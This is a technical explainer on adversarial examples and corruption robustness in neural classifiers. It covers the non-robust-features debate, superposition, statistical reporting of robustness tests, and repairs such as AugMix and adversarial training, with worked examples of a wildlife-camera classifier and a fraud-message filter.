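Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training puts weight on fragile patterns because those patterns really do help to predict the class. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made y · f(x + δ) as small as the perturbation set allows for every image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust.

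Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each identifies the class correctly 84% of the time, so training for accuracy alone does not favor A. But if an attacker can shift either feature by 0.2, A is still correct 79% of the time and B only 16%.

To test whether the images themselves make networks fragile, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set:

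1. Train a network to resist adversarial examples.
2. For each training image, take another training image at random and alter it until the network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the first image.
3. Give the altered image the first image's label.
4. Train a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

The altered images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with budgets in Euclidean distance:

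| Training of the final network | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Against adversarial examples, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second row shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the training images are suited to it. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the accuracy by at most two more percentage points.

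Their second construction tests whether fragile features alone are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class. They then labeled the image with that class. In one version, they chose the class at random. In the other, they always took the next class on the list, so that every dog had the label "frog". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified, correctly labeled ones:

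| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with the next class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the labels in the last row are all wrong, yet the network trained on them labeled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If it had learned from the visible dogs, it would have called real dogs frogs. The tiny changes toward "frog" must therefore have contained something that also helps to identify real frogs.

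### The replies to Ilyas and colleagues

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had also added faint robust features to the images. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy was 23.5% when trained on the randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images and 6.8% when trained on those with shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust features may therefore explain some of the accuracy in the random version, but they don't explain the accuracy in the shifted version.

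Networks may be able to learn from wrong labels without perturbed images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained on those unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on information about the first network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this information consists of useful features. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the second can learn that green suggests "frog". This can't explain the result with shifted labels, because those labels depend only on the original class.

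Nakkiran raised the strongest objection by building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack looks for a change that fools one network while ten others still classify the image correctly. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using a budget of 8/255 per color value:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
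| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the attacked images: correct labels on real images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the attacked images: next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on images from Nakkiran's attack learned from the visible objects and called most dogs frogs, so some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran also showed that such quirks can come from memorizing wrong labels. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 black and white images, 10% of them mislabeled. After one pass through the data, the network had not yet memorized the wrong labels and was robust. Once it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, changing each pixel value by 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

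Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They write that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features or to the dataset alone. They claim that removing the quirks would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful but fragile features would remain.

Training a new network on attacked images is also the best way to distinguish the two causes. If the new network does well on real images, the attack used features that generalize. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the shifted labels. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend, since they don't fool other networks, and networks trained on them don't do well on real images.

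### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature that equals the class, +1 or −1, with probability p, and d weak features, each with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the strong feature matches the class with probability p = 95%, and there are d = 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of η = 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak feature is nearly useless because its standard deviation is 1. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, or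 the reverse, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. This attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. To reach 99% accuracy, it may err on at most one input in 100. The strong feature is wrong on five in 100, so in at least four of those five cases the classifier must trust the weak features instead. After the attack, the weak features contradict the strong one on the 95% of inputs where the strong one is right. These inputs look exactly like the earlier cases, so the classifier again trusts the weak features at least four times out of five, and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 95%/5, or 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − e has a robust accuracy of at most

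e · p/(1 − p)

The proof depends on the strong feature being imperfect. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Accuracy and robustness therefore may conflict but don't have to, and measurements are needed to show how much accuracy is lost for robustness on real images.

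### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation once a classifier makes some errors in random noise. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

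distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically moves the image by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest errors are much closer:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Even a classifier that fails on only one noisy copy in a million has an error within the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. A curved boundary doesn't move errors much farther away, because a theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.5 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

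Training on noise reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate in noise for each CIFAR-10 test image and found that networks trained on noise still misclassified many noisy copies of most images. The size of the attacks can explain some earlier results that seem to contradict the connection between noise and attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and FGSM still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves a digit by a distance of 7, which is 28 times the standard deviation of the stronger noise they used. If the boundary between classes were flat, a network could resist attacks of that size only if its error rate in noise were far too small to measure.

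Ilyas and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise. Fragile features are one possible reason, since noise should disturb them more than robust ones. A tester can check whether attacks exploit anything beyond ordinary noise errors by measuring the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example for the same images. If the adversarial examples are much closer than the formula predicts, the network has an additional weakness.

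### Robust learning may need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied a theoretical model in which too little training data can prevent an accurate classifier from being robust. According to Ilyas and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier in this model, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values.

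A small calculation with similar data shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has 10,000 values, and each averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The best classifier gives every value the same weight. A learner that doesn't know this estimates the weights by averaging its examples, after reversing the signs for the second class. With one example, each weight is 1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 5. On ordinary inputs, the errors in the weights mostly cancel. But an attacker gains ε Σ |wᵢ|, and in that sum every error counts. For a change of up to 0.5 per value, the approximate results are:

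| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.15 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 1.51 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Clean accuracy is almost perfect from the start, so it does not show that the classifier needs more data. The linear explanation leaves out why training puts weight on the wrong values, and the example shows that a shortage of data is one reason.

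More data alone may not make real networks robust, though. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used an artificial image task with nearly unlimited training data, and adversarial errors still occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce removed about 90% of these errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the errors were therefore on images that ordinary training would never include. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, which gives the minimum amount of data needed for robust learning but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training on that much data will produce a robust network.

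Researchers could separate this explanation from the one about fragile features by training networks on more real data, with and without adversarial examples. If a shortage of data is the main problem, robust accuracy should rise in both cases. If fragile features are the main problem, networks trained without adversarial examples should stay fragile, because the additional images contain the same features. Ilyas and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible. A network that must ignore fragile features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images.

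### Features that share the same neurons

A layer with n neurons can represent n features without overlap, each as its own direction at right angles to the others. Networks seem to pack in more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length one, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

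The second term is interference. It is small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can slightly activate many at once. If 80 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target appears to rise by 80 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.4, although nothing in the image corresponds to that increase. This is the linear explanation applied to features inside the network instead of color values.

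*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) found that a small network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as it developed superposition, the representation of more features than it has neurons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this experiment with networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarer in the data, the networks represented more features and generally became more vulnerable. Training the networks against adversarial examples made them represent fewer features.

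Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18 models more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which suggests that features overlap less in the robust models. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18, images altered by a PGD attack activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

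Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the best causal evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They used an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the largest sum of evidence, so they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD made closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another ranged from 5%, when nothing forced the networks to arrange their features alike, to 98%, when correlations in the data did.

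Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps in that layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Interference therefore shapes attacks when the layer has very few dimensions, but it explains little about them in the wider network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that adversarial robustness in these experiments stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. If overlap at this layer were the main cause, the wider networks should have been clearly more robust. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

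Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. The training reduced it for hard tasks and small networks, by up to 60% on ten-class problems. On two-class problems, the estimated number of features rose to as much as twice its original value while the networks became more robust. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. These counts depend on the quality of the sparse autoencoders, but they are hard to reconcile with superposition being the only cause of vulnerability to small changes.

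*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training against attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But he had made the strong features 30 times as large, so dropping the weak ones hardly increased the loss.

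An experiment on real images could compare networks of different widths with the same training data and clean accuracy. If interference is the main cause, the wider networks should be more robust. If fragile features in the data are the main cause, width should have little effect on robustness, and attacks on any of the networks should still produce images that a new network can learn from.

### Which failures each explanation covers

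Most of this evidence concerns adversarial images. The table shows how far each explanation extends to other changes:

| Explanation | Corruptions | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes add up | No, since random changes mostly cancel | Not directly, since words have no tiny steps |
| Fragile features | Yes, if the damage removes the features | Yes, for misleading clues such as shared words |
| Errors in noise | Noise, but not fog or blur | No, since the argument needs Gaussian noise |
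| Too little data | In a broader sense: training without damaged images | In a broader sense: training without similar typos |
| Overlapping features | Little evidence | Possible but largely untested |

The fragile-features explanation applies most widely because its definition works with any set of perturbations. It covers the shared words that misled Jia and Liang's reading comprehension models, since such words usually do point to the answer. It would also cover the small image patches that BagNets use if those turned out to be fragile. The explanation is also consistent with a network being robust to one kind of change and fragile to another, like the CIFAR-10 networks that resisted adversarial changes but did badly on foggy images.

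Language models also have far more features to represent than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions. The survey found that robustness to corruptions followed clean accuracy in the vision experiments, so there is no evidence yet that interference explains failures on corrupted inputs.

Aliasing can make predictions change under one-pixel shifts even in a network whose features are all robust to noise, so none of the five explanations is needed to account for these changes.

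## Reporting the results and repairing the model

A tester who reports only that accuracy fell from 80% to 79% after a one-pixel shift leaves out the 190 or more predictions that changed. Developers need both the accuracy and the changed predictions to decide whether to repair the model, and later to check whether the repair worked.

### What a test report should contain

The table shows what a tester could report for the example of 1,000 shifted photographs, assuming that the predicted class also changed for 40 of the 110 images misclassified both times. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

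| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | 1,000 labeled photographs kept out of training |
| Perturbation set | The original and one copy shifted by one pixel |
| Clean accuracy | 80.0% ± 2.5 points |
| Accuracy after the shift | 79.0% ± 2.5 points |
| Flip rate | 23.0% ± 2.6 points |
| Robust accuracy over both versions | 70.0% ± 2.8 points |
| Label check | People labeled 200 shifted images, and none had changed class |
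| Overlap with training | Training used random crops, which include shifts |

If a label check of 200 images finds no invalid ones, up to about 1.5% of the whole set could still be invalid. If the perturbation has a strength, such as the width of a blur, the tester should report the result for each level as well as the average. For an attack, the report should also include the budget, the search method and the number of steps, so readers can judge how thorough the search was.

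Versions of the same photograph tend to fail together, so the tester should treat each photograph, with all its versions, as one observation when computing the confidence interval. A test of 1,000 photographs, each in 775 rotated and shifted versions, therefore has 1,000 observations, not 775,000.

### Testing whether accuracy changed

Both accuracies are measured on the same 1,000 photographs, so a test for two independent samples is unsuitable. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same inputs. The test works equally well for comparing one classifier before and after a perturbation.

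The test uses only the images on which the outcome changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the perturbation has no effect on accuracy, the two kinds of change are equally likely. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (100 − 90)²/(100 + 90) = 100/190 ≈ 0.53

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If losses and gains were equally likely, a difference of ten or more would occur almost half the time. The change in accuracy is therefore not significant, although at least 19% of the predictions changed.

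A common correction for small samples subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 81/190, or 0.43. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this version when b + c is at least 25, and an exact binomial test with probability 1/2 when the sum is smaller.

The same drop in accuracy can be significant if fewer predictions change. Suppose another classifier also falls from 80% to 79%, but with only 15 losses and 5 gains. Twenty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so this drop is significant. There is stronger evidence that the shift lowers the second classifier's accuracy, even though that classifier is much more stable than the first. McNemar's test can't replace the flip rate, because it tests only whether losses outnumber gains.

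Running many such tests is also likely to produce false alarms. Even if no corruption had any effect, about four of the 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet-C would appear significant at the 5% level.

### Data augmentation and AugMix

The simplest repair is data augmentation, which means adding changed copies of the training images with their original labels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined many simple changes so that a network wouldn't just memorize one of them. Their method creates a new training image in three steps:

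1. Apply one to three random operations in a row, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colors. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

The last step limits how much the result can differ from the original. The operations still need checking, since some color changes can turn an image of one bird species into an image of another.

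AugMix makes two such images from each original and adds a penalty for giving the three versions different probabilities:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · (1/3) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ, M), with KL(p, M) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/M(c))

Here p₀ holds the class probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ hold those for the changed images, and M is the average of all three. L is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the network gives "toucan" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three versions, and "pelican" the rest, the penalty before weighting is 0.14. If all three versions get the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. The first term, which depends on the correct label, keeps the network from giving every image the same answer.

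On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4% and its mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%, with both measured relative to AlexNet's. Its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, random operations alone lowered the error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the images as well lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variety of the training images.

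### When training on noise helps with other damage

Augmentation can also help only with the change used in training. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on distorted photographs in 16 categories. Each network was more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to the guessing rate of 6.25% on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

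Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on all the distortions except one of these two kinds of noise correctly classified only 11% to 14% of images with the noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise correctly classified more than 70%.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a better result by continuing to train an ordinary ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise on half of the images. Accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, although the network had trained on none of them. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used much stronger noise, but starting from a trained network and keeping half of the images clean may also have contributed to the difference. Training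 with noise can improve accuracy on other corruptions, but developers have to measure whether it does.

### Why familiar perturbations stop testing generalization

If a network trained on fog, testing it on fog is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar damage. Leaving fog out of training may not be enough, because a different operation can produce similar images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of motion blur. The augmentation method AugMix excludes blurring, but it can average several shifted copies of a photograph, which produces an image very similar to a motion-blurred one.

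They measured this similarity by how each change moved an image's features in an ordinary network. For each corruption, they took the average movement and found the closest match among 100,000 random augmentations. Error tended to be lower when the match was closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions. One close match is informative because a network needs only a few similar training images to learn to handle a corruption.

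Mintun and colleagues then chose ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives error rates:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of simple edits | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
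| Patch Gaussian, noise in random squares | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix seem equally good. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its own. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the kinds of corruption into training, development and final test sets, as with ordinary data.

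The same caution applies to AugMix's low flip rate. AugMix excludes the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but it trains on shifted and rotated images, and the flip-rate benchmark includes both.

### Adversarial training

Data augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes, so a network can still fail on a rare change that an attacker would find. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst change instead. It looks for network weights θ that solve

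minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

where S(x) is the perturbation set of the image x. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Search for the image in S(x) with the highest loss, usually with a few steps of PGD.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on that image.

The search has to start again after each adjustment, because the old adversarial image may no longer be the worst one. With ten PGD steps, every update requires ten additional gradient computations. Hendrycks and colleagues write that adversarial training tends to take about ten times as long as standard training.

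The search finds only an approximate maximum. If it is too weak, training may make the network's errors harder to find instead of making the network robust, so developers need a stronger attack for the final test.

Rusak and colleagues' measurements for ResNet-50 show how the two repairs differ. The attack could change each color value by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one level in an image file:

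| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C without noise | Under the small attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 32.0% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training gave by far the best protection against the attack, but the lowest accuracy on corrupted images. The adversarially trained network was already less accurate on clean images, which accounts for much of the deficit. It kept 53% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while the ordinary network kept 56%.

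The results on CIFAR-10 were less negative. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 27.2% and halved the flip probability, but raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%. AugMix did better on all three measures, with 12.5% error on corrupted images and 5.1% on clean ones. Adversarial training is therefore a poor choice if nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

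### How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks with that of ordinary ones. All came from RobustBench, the public ranking of defenses. For 184 of them, Bunzel found an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of networks in parentheses:

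| Images and attack budget | All matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | −7.6 (96) | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | −3.5 (20) | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per color value | −17.5 (38) | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per color value | −8.5 (30) | −8.5 (30) |

The averages range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel had no published accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. If the larger network would have been more accurate, the comparison understates the loss in accuracy. It also understates the loss for robust networks that were trained on additional images, as about a quarter of those in the first row were.

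The 20.21-point gap that Bunzel reports for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The most robust network there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, so the gap implies 95.34% for the ordinary network, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. A CIFAR-10 result seems to have ended up in the CIFAR-100 comparison, so the 14.0 points from exact matches are more trustworthy, though they come from only ten networks.

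Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network, while the tables give an average of 87.5%. The tables match the accuracies on RobustBench, so they are the better source.

An average over networks from 2018 to 2024 can also overstate how much clean accuracy is lost by adopting a good recent one. The ten most robust networks in the first row have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, about six points above the average for that row. In theory, accuracy and robustness can conflict on some tasks, but these differences also reflect training methods, network size and data.

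### Are more accurate models more robust?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied this question with 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They separated two meanings of "more robust". If network A falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on a new set, while network B falls from 90% to 76%, A loses much less accuracy, but B is still slightly more accurate on the new images.

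To account for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary networks. It predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the original ones. They then defined

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on original images)

relative robustness = accuracy on new images with the repair − accuracy on new images without it

If the curve predicts 72% for A and 84% for B, A's effective robustness is +3 points and B's is −8. A repair should improve both effective and relative robustness. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on similar frames from the same video, scored by the worst frame. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so users would have been better off with the ordinary network.

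Clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted how ordinary networks did on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs. More accurate networks did better, but all of them lost accuracy. Robustness to artificial changes was a poor guide to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. A good ImageNet-C score therefore can't replace a test on photographs from the place where the classifier will be used.

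More training data was the only repair that helped on several of the natural test sets, and the gains were small. One network trained with 300 million additional images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but another network trained on the same images showed no gain in effective robustness.

Those models are old, and newer ones trained on web images match or beat people on most of the distortions in LAION-C. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often corruptions, colored masks, changes of style and other perturbations made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. On average, this failure rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size.

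Larger models usually have more training data, so each of these figures includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for 0.5 points and a tenfold increase in model size for 12.5. Accounting for model size reduces the predicted benefit of using the largest dataset instead of the smallest from about 13 points to 2. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so this division between data and model size is uncertain. A large DINOv2 model trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

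The tests did not include gradient-based attacks, and the standard networks on RobustBench show that high accuracy on clean images offers no protection against them. More accurate models are usually more reliable on images with ordinary damage, but a developer who expects attacks has to test for them separately.

### A photo classifier facing ordinary damage

Suppose a park service sorts photographs from wildlife cameras, and rain, fog or poor light damages one in five. Nobody is trying to fool the classifier, so the average result is the right basis for the decision. If d is the share of damaged photographs, then

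expected accuracy = (1 − d) · clean accuracy + d · accuracy on damaged images

Until the park has its own measurements, it can use Rusak and colleagues' ImageNet results for ResNet-50. The third option in the table is to train on stylized images and on noise from a second network, which learns to produce the noise that causes the most errors.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | Expected, with 20% damaged |
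|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 68.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Learned noise and stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 54.2% |

AugMix is the best choice here. The third option would be better only if more than 44% of the photographs were damaged. A larger model trained on more varied images might outperform all four, if the park's computers can run it.

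The park should then label several hundred of its own damaged photographs and repeat the comparison. If fog is the main problem, adding simulated fog to the training images makes sense. The park would then need photographs with other damage, such as drops on the lens, to test whether any improvement extends beyond fog.

### A text filter facing deliberate evasion

On a marketplace that blocks fraudulent messages, senders rewrite a blocked message until it gets through. Suppose the marketplace compares an ordinary filter with one trained on misspellings and synonyms found by an attack program, and people have checked that the edited messages are still fraudulent. The inner maximum in adversarial training is then found by searching through possible edits instead of by taking small steps in color.

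| | Ordinary filter | Adversarially trained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Catches unmodified fraud | 96% | 93% |
| Catches fraud after a search for edits | 20% | 65% |
| Blocks honest messages by mistake | 1% | 2% |

Out of 100,000 messages a day, 1,000 are fraudulent. Let q be the share of fraudulent messages whose senders search for edits. The ordinary filter then misses 40 + 760q fraudulent messages a day, and the trained filter misses 70 + 280q. The trained filter misses fewer when q exceeds about 6%.

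If half of the fraudulent messages come from such senders, the original filter misses 420 fraudulent messages and the trained filter misses 210, but the trained filter also blocks 990 more honest messages. The marketplace could adopt the trained filter and have staff review doubtful messages before blocking them. It shouldn't base the decision on today's q alone, since more senders will search for edits once they learn that this works.

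The 65% figure is valid only if the attack program searched against the trained filter itself. Messages altered to fool the ordinary filter would be an easier test, because edits that fool one text classifier often fail on another. The tester should also try edits that the training left out, such as invisible characters or complete paraphrases. Removing invisible characters before classification and limiting how often a sender can retry would make the attacker's search harder without retraining.
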